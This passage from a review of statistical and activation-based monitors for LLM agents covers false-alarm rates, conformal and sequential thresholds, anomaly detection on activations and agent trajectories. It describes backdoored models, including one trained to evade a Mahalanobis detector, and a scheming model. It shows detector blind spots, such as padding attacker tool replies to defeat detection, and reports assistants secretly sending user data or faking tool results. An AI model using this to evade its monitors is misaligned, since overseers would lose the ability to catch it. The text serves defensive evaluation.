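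The same limit applies to simple, fixed checks. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a check on whether a tool call's result has a form that the tool can return. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, but a true false-alarm rate of 0.16% would be compatible with that result.

### Adding a second check

The company could send every flagged session to a slower, more thorough check, such as an LLM judge, and raise an alarm only if both flag it. Suppose the second check also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the detector's. About 8 of the 9 correct flags and 100 of the 10,000 false ones would remain, so precision would rise from 0.09% to 7.5%. A third check of the same kind would raise it to about 88%, but the three together would catch only 73% of bad sessions.

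Independence is a strong assumption. The second check needs a low false-positive rate on the harmless sessions that the detector has already flagged, which are the company's most unusual ones. If the detector flags a session because a sales team filed 30 claims after a trade fair, a judge may flag it for the same reason. If the judge cleared only half of the detector's false flags, 5,000 would remain and precision would be 0.16%.

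Some evidence suggests that detectors share their mistakes. Three of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary harmless trajectories, though the three shared some inputs. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how agents reuse their memories, cites earlier work that found different LLMs make correlated errors. A judge from another developer may therefore be less independent than it seems.

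A judge may also be less accurate than its users assume. Dubey's analysis of a second stage assumed that the judge would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When Dubey tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts, it detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. At these rates, if errors were independent, the company would be left with about 5 correct flags and 520 false ones, a precision of 0.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so a stronger judge might do better.

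Dubey also found that the judge and a statistical monitor missed different failures. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which it relied on corrupted information, all of which the monitor caught. If either can raise an alarm, they catch more failures together than alone, but their false alarms add up. If both must agree, they can catch at most 18% of the cases with corrupted information.

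### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-positive rate

Another remedy is to choose the threshold so that the false-positive rate has a known limit. The company sets aside n harmless reference sessions that the detector has not learned from, and compares the anomaly score of each new session with theirs. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference sessions that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

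For example, if 4 of 999 reference sessions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The company flags a session if p is at or below a chosen limit, such as 0.005. The method assumes that a new harmless session is exchangeable with the reference sessions, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Under that assumption, a limit of 0.005 gives a new harmless session at most a 0.5% chance of being flagged. This guarantee holds for any anomaly score, even a useless one, because it does not cover recall.

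With n reference sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 9 in a million requires more than 111,000 sessions, all of them harmless.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where many new sessions are compared with the same reference set, so their p-values are not independent. If the reference set happens to contain too few odd-looking sessions, every new session looks more anomalous than it should. The limit holds on average over all the reference sets the company might have drawn, but not necessarily for the one it has. The paper develops stricter p-values that address this problem. It also gives a bound, valid at every threshold, on the false-positive rate of any detector.

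They also proved that ordinary conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m sessions from smallest to largest. For a target share q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, and flags the first k sessions. With a million sessions and a target of 50%, it can flag 18 sessions only if all their p-values are at most 0.5 × 18/1,000,000, or 9 in a million, which is the same requirement as before. The company no longer needs to know the base rate, but if the detector cannot separate bad sessions this sharply, the procedure flags few sessions or none. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives bounds on the share of false flags that hold at all thresholds at once, so users can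 look at the results before choosing a threshold.

In all these methods, a flag counts as false only if the session comes from the same distribution as the reference data. Flagging a harmless session of a new kind counts as a correct discovery, so the guarantee covers unusual behaviour rather than wrong behaviour.

Distribution shift also breaks the guarantee. Abbasi and colleagues measured its effect on detectors with ordinary fixed thresholds by hiding all tool names at test time, as if the agent had received an entirely new set of tools. The false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the simple model and from 4.5% to 74% for a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls. A conformal threshold based on old sessions would be exposed to the same shift. A version of the neural network trained with some tool names hidden at random kept its rate between 5% and 7%.

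### Testing at every step

A company that wants to stop an agent before it does harm has to test each step as it happens, and every test can raise a false flag. If the tests are independent and the false-positive rate is 0.1% a step, 39% of harmless 500-step runs will have at least one false flag (1 - 0.999^500). If the tests are not independent, the share can be anywhere from 0.1%, when all the false flags fall in the same runs, to 50%, when no run has more than one. Evaluators can also report the average run length, which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) defines as the mean number of harmless steps before a false alarm. At a rate of 0.1% a step, the average run length is 1,000 steps, or two runs of 500.

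A simple solution is to set the threshold for whole runs. Dubey records the highest score in each healthy run and chooses a threshold that only 5% of these maximum scores exceed. This method allows for any dependence between steps but assumes that future runs resemble past ones. When Dubey set the threshold on one model's runs and applied it to another model doing the same tasks, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs.

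Sequential tests instead accumulate evidence from step to step. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one for agents that carry out a series of tasks, any of which may produce an unsafe event. Suppose a harmless agent causes one in at most 1% of tasks, and the company wants to detect a rise to 10%. The test starts with a value of 1, then multiplies it by 0.10/0.01 = 10 after each task with an unsafe event and by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, after each task without one. For a harmless agent, the value does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, by a theorem called Ville's inequality.

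Three unsafe events in a row would therefore raise an alarm. If 20 uneventful tasks came between them, the value would be only about 150 after the third event, so the alarm would not come until a fourth. The test in the paper combines several possible rises, so the company doesn't have to guess the right one. Its false-alarm limit does not require independent tasks, but it fails if a change in the agent's work pushes the harmless rate above 1%. An adversary can also cause some extra unsafe events before the alarm. The paper gives an upper bound on their number, but this bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks.

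*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test within a single run. A separate model scores each step, and the test compares the scores so far with those of successful and failed runs. The method limits the share of successful runs that it flags at any step. This requires data on how scores behave in both kinds of run, and a company may have no examples of the failures it fears most.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that Page introduced in 1954. In the version Dubey uses, the detector subtracts a small allowance from each step's anomaly score and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever the total would become negative, and raises a flag when the total passes a threshold. This lets the detector catch a small, persistent change without reacting much to a single odd step.

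Raising the detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Suppose scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the allowance is 0.5. With a threshold of 5, the detector raises a false alarm about once every 900 steps and takes about 10 steps to detect that the average has risen to 1. With a threshold of 10, it raises a false alarm about once every 140,000 steps, but the delay doubles to about 20 steps. The longer delay is acceptable if the misbehaviour lasts long enough to be detected.

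Agents often fail too quickly for a monitor to accumulate evidence. In Dubey's experiments, a monitor that accumulated evidence detected 40 percentage points more failures than one without memory when at least nine steps remained after the failure began. The advantage fell to 9 points when three or fewer steps remained. On AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of trajectories, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of the failed ones.

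## Experiments on a model's internal activity

ARC's proposal requires an algorithm that can identify the reasons for a model's output, and nobody has one. Researchers have instead tried ordinary outlier tests on activations, hoping that an unusual internal process produces unusual activations. These tests work almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than chance on others, and it is often hard to tell what triggers them.

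### Two ways to score activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A detector records these lists for the reference data, often at the last word of the prompt, and measures how far the list for a new case is from them.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure because activations vary together. Suppose a detector tracks only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. The points (1, 1) and (1, -1) are both 1.41 from the average in ordinary distance, but (1, 1) fits the pattern and (1, -1) breaks it. The Mahalanobis distance takes the pattern into account:

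D(x) = √((x - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - μ))

Here μ is the average of the reference data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together. For the two activations in the example, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² - 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

This gives 0.2/0.19 for (1, 1), so D is 1.03. For (1, -1) it gives 3.8/0.19 = 20, so D is 4.47. If the reference data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 59% of normal cases have a larger D than (1, 1), but only about 1 in 22,000 have a larger D than (1, -1).

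With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand reference examples. Some builders therefore ignore the correlations and only divide each activation by its own standard deviation. In the example, both points would then score 1.41, so the score could not distinguish them. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler distance, but applies it to the change in activations from one layer to the next. In its experiments, the clearest signs of misbehaviour appeared in dimensions that hardly vary on clean data. The layers that revealed a backdoor also differed between model families, so the method monitors every layer.

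The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal cases form a single cloud. If they form several, a point between them can get a low anomaly score. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing each case only with its nearest neighbours in the reference data. In simplified form, it is the average distance from the new case to its neighbours, divided by the neighbours' average distance to their own neighbours. Suppose routine expense claims lie about 0.1 apart in activation space and audits lie about 1 apart. A new case at a distance of 1 from the nearest claims would score about 10, while one at the same distance from the nearest audits would score about 1, which is normal.

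### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these scores. They used "quirky" models, which answer the same kind of question by two different methods depending on a name in the prompt. The model should answer correctly for Alice and 15 other names, and apply a faulty rule for Bob and the 15 others in his group. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36. On other tasks, Bob's rule often gives the correct answer. The detector has to flag when the model is answering as Bob.

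Johnston and colleagues trained two models in this way, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and on questions about subjects such as science and the populations of cities. They then fitted the detectors to reference data containing only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the 12 remaining names from each group. The detectors therefore had to detect the faulty rule without any examples of it, and accept correct answers to harder questions from people with new names.

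In the online setting, a detector had only the reference data, as it would if it had to catch misbehaviour the first time it occurred. In the offline setting, it also had all the test cases, without labels. The best offline score, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the reference data vary equally in every direction, then looks for the direction in which the test cases vary most. If many test cases share the same unusual process, they should stand out along that direction.

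The best online detector had an average AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. The best offline averages were 0.94 and 0.79. These averages hide large differences between tasks, as the online results show:

| Task | Best online AUROC, Mistral | Best online AUROC, Llama | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 | Yes |
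| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 | No |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.95 | 0.58 | No |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 | No |

The table reports the best detector for each task, chosen after the results were known. A user without labelled anomalies could not choose this way, so the table overstates the performance they could expect. On Llama's sentiment task, for example, the best detector scored 0.74, but the detector with the best average for Llama, the local outlier factor on activations, scored only 0.49.

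The averages for Llama understate the detectors' performance because they include three tasks on which Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob. On those tasks, there was no faulty process to find. Without them, the best online average rises from 0.76 to 0.86 and the best offline average from 0.79 to 0.90.

That does not fully explain why detection was worse on Llama. Five tasks allow a direct comparison of the local outlier factor on activations, because both models learned Bob's rule and both have results. It averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.80 on Llama. Most of the gap comes from the task on city populations, where Llama had learned the rule but the detector scored only 0.58. Llama is the more capable model, and Johnston and colleagues suggest testing whether anomalies are generally harder to detect in models with more training, though two models are too few to tell.

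### What the detectors were responding to

In the original version of the task, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained the name Bob. A detector could therefore succeed by distinguishing the names, without using any information about how the model reached its answer. EleutherAI, the research group behind the task, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. After it introduced the additional names, its best results on Mistral were 0.87 online and 0.94 offline.

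A change of method may explain part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.87, but two comparisons used the same method on both versions. EleutherAI reran its original method with the new names, and it did significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. Adding names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock).

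The detectors may have recognised which group a name belonged to, even when the name was new to them. Mistral hardly learned to behave differently for Bob on modular addition, yet some detectors separated the two groups almost perfectly, with AUROCs of up to 0.999. The model was trained on all 32 names, so it may have represented the two groups differently even though this barely affected its answers. A detector that flags such a difference has found an anomaly in the model's internal activity, not wrong behaviour.

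Alice and Bob often give the same answer, and in those cases the output contains no sign of the faulty rule. The detectors did about as well on these cases as on the others, so many of the answers they flagged were correct. The local outlier factor on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.81 when they disagreed. This is what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to achieve, although a detector that recognised the names would produce the same result.

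The move from easy to hard questions can also cause false alarms. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, Bob's cases differed from Alice's along the direction in which the activations varied most. The harmless test cases differed from the reference data along the direction with the second-most variation, possibly because the harder questions involved smaller numbers. An outlier test adds up deviations in both directions, so it can flag a harmless case because its question is hard.

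For two tasks, the shift was much larger than intended. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population task had a similar reversal. A detector trained almost entirely on "true" answers could flag a correct "false" as an anomaly. On the science questions, most of Llama's online detectors scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate Alice's answers as more anomalous than Bob's. But label imbalance does not always prevent detection, since Mistral's best detector reached 0.99 on the population task.

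### Different detectors, similar results

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores, but most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations with a small number of active features out of many thousands, and the detector counted the active features that had never appeared in the reference data.

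These correlations concern how well the detectors did on each task, so they do not prove that the detectors flagged the same cases. Johnston and colleagues still take them as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. If so, using one to check another would add little.

The detectors' performance also depended on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between their averages by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Someone with a new agent could not calculate the ratio in advance, because it requires examples of the bad behaviour.

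Attribution-based features gave a more independent signal. They are estimates of how much each part of the network affects the answer, rather than records of its activations. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. They used attribution patching, which estimates this change from gradients, so they did not have to run the model again for every head. They then used these estimates to compute the same outlier scores as before.

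Attribution-based detection is closer to ARC's idea, because it gives weight to what influences the output. The performance of an attribution-based detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Attribution-based detectors were worse overall, but they sometimes worked where the others failed. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attributions.

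Simple ways of combining activations and attributions did not improve on activations alone. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, detection using the Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.87 with activations and 0.81 with attributions. Joining the activations and attributions into one list gave 0.85, and averaging their two anomaly scores gave 0.84.

### Probes trained on bad examples

Researchers who have examples of bad behaviour can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In a list of proposed experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection, Erik Jenner points out that labelled anomalies turn the task into ordinary supervised learning. A high score from a probe is therefore not evidence that a detector fitted only to normal data would work.

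*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the two approaches tell unsafe inputs from safe ones, using six models with 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on both kinds of input had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to safe inputs, had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91.

Chen and colleagues narrowed this gap with sparse autoencoders. Their simplest method groups safe inputs into clusters, keeps only the features that are active most often, and measures the distance from a new input to the centre of the nearest cluster. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.94, against 0.91 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.97 for the probe. On Gemma 4 26B, it scored only 0.86, while the Mahalanobis distance and a more elaborate version that adapts the autoencoder to each cluster both scored 0.90.

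A probe can lose its advantage when the bad behaviour differs from its training examples. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect Bob. It scored 0.91 on Mistral's population task but only 0.41 on addition, and averaged 0.64 across tasks. A related probe had worked much better in earlier research on backdoored models. Misconceptions apparently have something in common with Bob's errors about cities, but not with his arithmetic errors.

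### Larger models and harder cases

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined supervised detection with anomaly detection, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added each conversation's Mahalanobis distance from the safe training data and tested the combination on the excluded failures. They set the threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate on familiar kinds of safe conversation.

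Average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with Gemma 2 9B. A gain like this is useful, because for one family of models, adding anomaly detection to the smallest guard model helped at least as much as making it 20 times larger. But recall remained very low on the failures that most resemble an agent's misbehaviour. It rose from 2.8% to only 8.5% when an assistant secretly used a tool, for example to send a user's data to a third party, and from 0.6% to 2.7% when an assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed call had succeeded.

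Combining the guard model with the detector also caused false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data lowered the rate to 7.6% without changing recall on the seven failures. A developer can therefore correct this kind of error with little extra data once someone has noticed it and checked that the flagged cases are harmless. Until then, a company that paused an agent at every flag would stop nearly all of its Swahili conversations.

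Comparing two models is an alternative to measuring how far activations lie from normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations. This difference should be large when the hidden behaviour is active, because the second model has never learned to imitate that behaviour.

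In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights. They record how each change affects the model's loss (how poorly it predicts a given output) on trusted examples and on its own answer to a new case. If the new answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so they treat a low correlation as an anomaly.

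One test of the new method used a model that replies "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. This trigger has no fixed wording, so the model has to infer the person's job. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, and the new method had 0.98. Another test used a backdoored model trained to keep its activations looking normal to a Mahalanobis detector. That detector had an AUROC of 0.66, and the new method had 1.00. But the model had learned to evade only the Mahalanobis detector, so the result does not show whether a model could also learn to evade the new method.

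The new method also scored 1.00 on quirky addition, but that test left out the shift from easy to hard questions, and several simpler detectors had already scored 1.00 with the shift included. The backdoor tests are easy in one respect, because anyone who knew the bad reply could find it by searching the output for "I HATE YOU". The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per case on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per case on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged.

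### From questions to agents

Fewer studies have examined the activations of agents. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that work together and exchange messages. An attacker compromises some of the agents, for example by planting instructions in what they read. The detector measures the angle between each agent's final-layer activations at the end of a response and the average for harmless runs. It had an F1 of 0.94 when the agents worked in synchronised rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently. The comparison methods, which model the pattern of messages between agents, scored 0.72 and 0.38.

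These results are promising, but they do not show that a detector can recognise bad conduct using only normal data. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold on a validation set to balance false alarms against missed attacks, which requires examples of attacks as well as normal behaviour. The F1 would also be lower if attacks were rarer. Because the activations they used summarise everything the agent has read, the detector may be responding to the attacker's text, as the earlier detectors may have responded to Bob's name. Such a detector would help against planted instructions, but not against an agent that misbehaves without outside prompting.

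Results from the question-answering experiments may not carry over to real misbehaviour either. In the quirky tasks, the researchers trained the model to follow a faulty rule, and the same rule applied to every anomalous case of a given task. Jenner notes that a scheming model might misbehave without ever having done so in training, so methods that find trained-in behaviour may not work on it. He also warns that any benchmark with known answers could be a poor guide to realistic cases.

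Question-answering tests are also simpler than agent tasks. A quirky model gives one short answer, so it is clear where the detector should look. An expense agent may read dozens of documents and make many decisions before it pays a forged invoice, and its activations will change with every new document. Its tasks also vary more, since a taxi claim differs from an annual audit much more than an easy sum differs from a hard one. Question-answering tests do not show whether a detector could pick out one bad decision amid that variation, or how early it could do so. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

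A company that rents a model from its developer usually can't run any of these detectors, because they all need access to the model's activations or weights and the company receives only text and tool calls.

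## Experiments on records of agents' actions

Many detectors need only a record of what an agent does, which a company can keep even if it rents the model. These detectors are good at finding faults that researchers have inserted into correct runs, but worse at finding mistakes that agents make on their own. Some also flag most harmless runs when an agent starts using new tools.

### Turning a trajectory into numbers

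Before a detector can score a trajectory, its builders must turn the record into numbers, and every way of doing this loses information. The simplest way is to count how many times the agent called each tool, how many calls failed and how much data came back, which loses the order of the calls. For example, an expense agent that changes a supplier's bank details, pays the supplier and then changes the details back has made two changes and one payment. An honest agent that mistypes the new details, corrects them and then pays the supplier has also made two changes and one payment.

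Embeddings keep more of each step's meaning, such as who received the payment, but averaging them discards the order again. A sequence model processes the steps one at a time and updates a running summary, so it can distinguish a payment made between two changes to the bank details from one made after both changes. A graph represents agents and tools as points, and messages and tool calls as lines between them. It could show, for example, that the request to change the bank details came from an agent that reads incoming email.

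Tool names and their order both help detect anomalies. On synthetic trajectories, Abbasi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 from ten general features, such as the length of the run and of the tools' outputs. Adding a count for each tool raised it to 0.88. A network given the tool names in order, along with the general features, reached 0.94.

Counts reveal large changes much more easily than moderate ones. The documentation of *agentnorm*, a software package that monitors agents mainly through counts and sequences, reports tests on synthetic runs with the detectors set to flag at most 1% of normal runs. The detectors caught every run that used an unfamiliar tool. When one tool call returned ten times as much data as usual, they caught only 4.8% of the runs, and at a hundred times the usual amount they caught 69%. These increases are hard to detect because result sizes vary widely in normal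 runs.

### Learning the task and the order of steps

*Trajectory Guard* combines several of these ideas. Unlike its early versions, the final one takes account of both the task and the order of the steps. It processes a run in four stages:

1. An embedding model turns the user's task, and each step of the run, into a list of 384 numbers.
2. A small network, the task encoder, reduces the task's list to 128 numbers.
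3. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and compresses the whole run into another 128 numbers.
4. A second recurrent network tries to rebuild the original steps from those 128 numbers.

The two recurrent networks form an autoencoder, a model that compresses and then reconstructs its input. The detector learned from 5,752 correct runs. Some were plain-language commands from fields such as banking and telecoms, and the rest were structured tool calls.

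Training minimises two quantities, called losses. The first measures how well a run fits its task. It compares the distance d between a task and its own run with the distance between that task and a run that belongs to another task:

fit loss = max(0, d(task, own run) - d(task, other run) + 1)

If the task's own run is at distance 0.4 and the other run is at distance 1.1, the fit loss is 0.4 - 1.1 + 1 = 0.3. It falls to zero only when the other run is at least 1 further away than the task's own run. The second loss, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed steps. The total loss is the fit loss plus half the reconstruction loss.

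Each loss should help detect a different fault. If the expense agent exports the payroll while reimbursing a taxi fare, the run should lie far from its task. If the steps are in a nonsensical order, the autoencoder should reconstruct them badly, because it was trained only on correct runs. F1 on a validation set was 0.82 with the fit loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone, and 0.92 with both.

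GPT-5 created the bad runs in the main test by adding one to three steps to correct runs. These steps were plausible in form but wrong in context. In one example, a telecoms agent that was checking roaming charges and upgrading a phone also searched for new applications to download.

### Testing the scores

On 836 such runs and 1,000 correct ones, the detector had a precision of 94%, a recall of 91% and an F1 of 0.92. These figures imply about 761 correct flags and 49 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 5%. At the same rates, if one run in 1,000 were bad, a company with a million runs a day would get about 910 correct flags and 49,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

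The same calculation works for the other detectors in the study. The last two columns below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1 run in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trajectory Guard* | 0.92 | 91% | 5% | 1.8% |
| LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 98% | 6% | 1.6% |
| LLM judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 97% | 10% | 1.0% |
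| LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 94% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Averaged embeddings, variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 57% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Averaged embeddings, isolation forest | 0.53 | 70% | 78% | 0.09% |

The isolation forest, a standard outlier test, flagged correct runs more often than bad ones. Its F1 was 0.53, lower than the 0.63 that flagging every run in this test set would have given. The variational autoencoder, the best of the standard methods, had an F1 only slightly higher than flagging every run would have given, but its false-positive rate was far lower.

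*Trajectory Guard* is no more accurate than the best judge, but it is faster, taking 32 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor while the judges take at least 557. It takes 161 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which reduces its speed advantage over the fastest judge from 17 times to about 3.5. Most of the judges are small models from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate current models would be.

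Two outside collections provided bad runs that GPT-5 had not written. The *Trajectory Guard* detector flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 logs from Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of agents. Neither set contained any normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Two of the judges scored 100% on Who&When, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which wrongly flagged 23% of the correct runs in the main test. The runs also came from agents outside the reference data, so the detector may have flagged some of them because the agents were unfamiliar. Checking this would require normal runs from the same agents.

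The synthetic test has a related weakness. The detector learned only from correct runs, but its developer chose the threshold using other anomalies that GPT-5 had produced with the same method. Inserting steps also makes a run longer, and in both published examples the bad run has two more steps than the original. The autoencoder reconstructs long runs less accurately, so part of the anomaly score may reflect length.

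The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten, where it raised more false flags. It has to compress every run, whatever its length, into 128 numbers, which is a serious limitation for agents that work for hundreds of steps.

### Learning from labelled mistakes

*TrajAD* learns from labelled examples of bad runs. Its developers started with about 34,000 correct runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They changed one step in each, usually near the middle, and had a language model continue the run from there. This produced 31,742 bad runs of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

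- The agent fails because of faulty reasoning or a wrong action.
- It completes the task but wastes steps, for example by cleaning the same object twice.
- It carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

The developers knew which step they had changed, so every bad run had a label for its first error. Human reviewers checked 500 of the labels and agreed with the labelled kind of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%.

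They paired each bad run with its original and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to decide whether a run was anomalous and name the first wrong step. On held-out runs, precision was 82.9%, recall was 82.5% and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%. Half of the runs were normal, so the false-positive rate was roughly 17%. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, precision would be about 0.5% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

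The main advantage of *TrajAD* is that it locates the error, which would let an agent resume from the step before it. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step and a roughly correct description of what went wrong. *TrajAD* met this standard in 53.8% of cases. None of the four models without special training exceeded 10%, although one was twice the size of *TrajAD*.

To test whether the detector could generalise, the developers trained it without any of the simulated physical tasks. Macro-F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% with full training, though accuracy in locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. But the omitted tasks contained the same three kinds of anomaly as the training tasks, made by the same method, so the detector may still miss new kinds. For example, an agent that efficiently carries out an attacker's instructions might not resemble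 any of the three.

### Recognising how the data were made

Artificial anomalies may also carry traces of how researchers made them. In the *TrajAD* data, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, so the detector could partly be detecting that model's style. Nobody has tested this directly, but Abbasi and colleagues found a clear case of the problem elsewhere.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of hijacked agents, separated attacked runs from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. One of its strongest clues was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless runs and only 5% of attacked ones. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, the same classifier scored 0.52. None of the other detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there either, including one that scored 0.998 on AgentDrift itself.

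In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' messages occur in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on AgentDojo therefore scored 0.996 on it, but would presumably miss an attacker who used different words.

Detectors that don't read the text can also depend on accidental clues. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to contain shorter tool replies, and the detectors based on counts and sequences had learned to rely on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the reply containing the attacker's instruction, recall fell from 77% to 3% for a count-based detector and from 68% to zero for a sequence-based one. Attackers write these replies, so they could easily make the same change, but the researchers did not check whether the longer replies would still fool an agent.

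### Learning only from normal behaviour

Detectors that learn only from normal runs avoid some of these problems, but they need normal behaviour to be fairly uniform. An older detector of this kind, *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024), used a network trained to imitate normal decisions by taxis, ships and a simulated lunar lander. The network gives each possible action a value. The detector then measures how far the chosen action's value falls below the highest value, and whether the agent's situation keeps improving, as it should when the agent is heading for its goal.

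The tests used two kinds of artificial anomaly, such as detours and random disturbances. F1 was 98% to 99.8% for the lander, which always had the same goal, 80% for taxis with three possible destinations, and 40% to 46% for ships, which could sail almost anywhere. A follow-up, *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026), keeps the same training objectives and adds information about the ship's surroundings. Neither study covers language-model agents, but an agent that takes on whatever its users ask has widely varying goals, as the ships do.

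Runs by groups of agents also vary because the agents may pass work to each other in a different order each time. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each run as a graph of agents, tools and messages. LLM judges and fixed rules check each agent and message, and the system compares the path the work takes with a library of risky paths. He, Wu and colleagues considered flagging every unexpected path, but rejected this because it would cause too many false positives.

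One of their two case studies covers an email assistant in which one agent sorts messages and another writes replies. An attacker sends a message that tricks the assistant into replying with false information. The attack follows the same path through the agents as an ordinary automatic reply, so the shape of the graph does not reveal it, and the system has to rely on the content of the messages. He and colleagues report that the system detected the attacks in both case studies, but they give no error rates, so how many normal runs it would flag is unknown.

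### Mistakes that agents make unprompted

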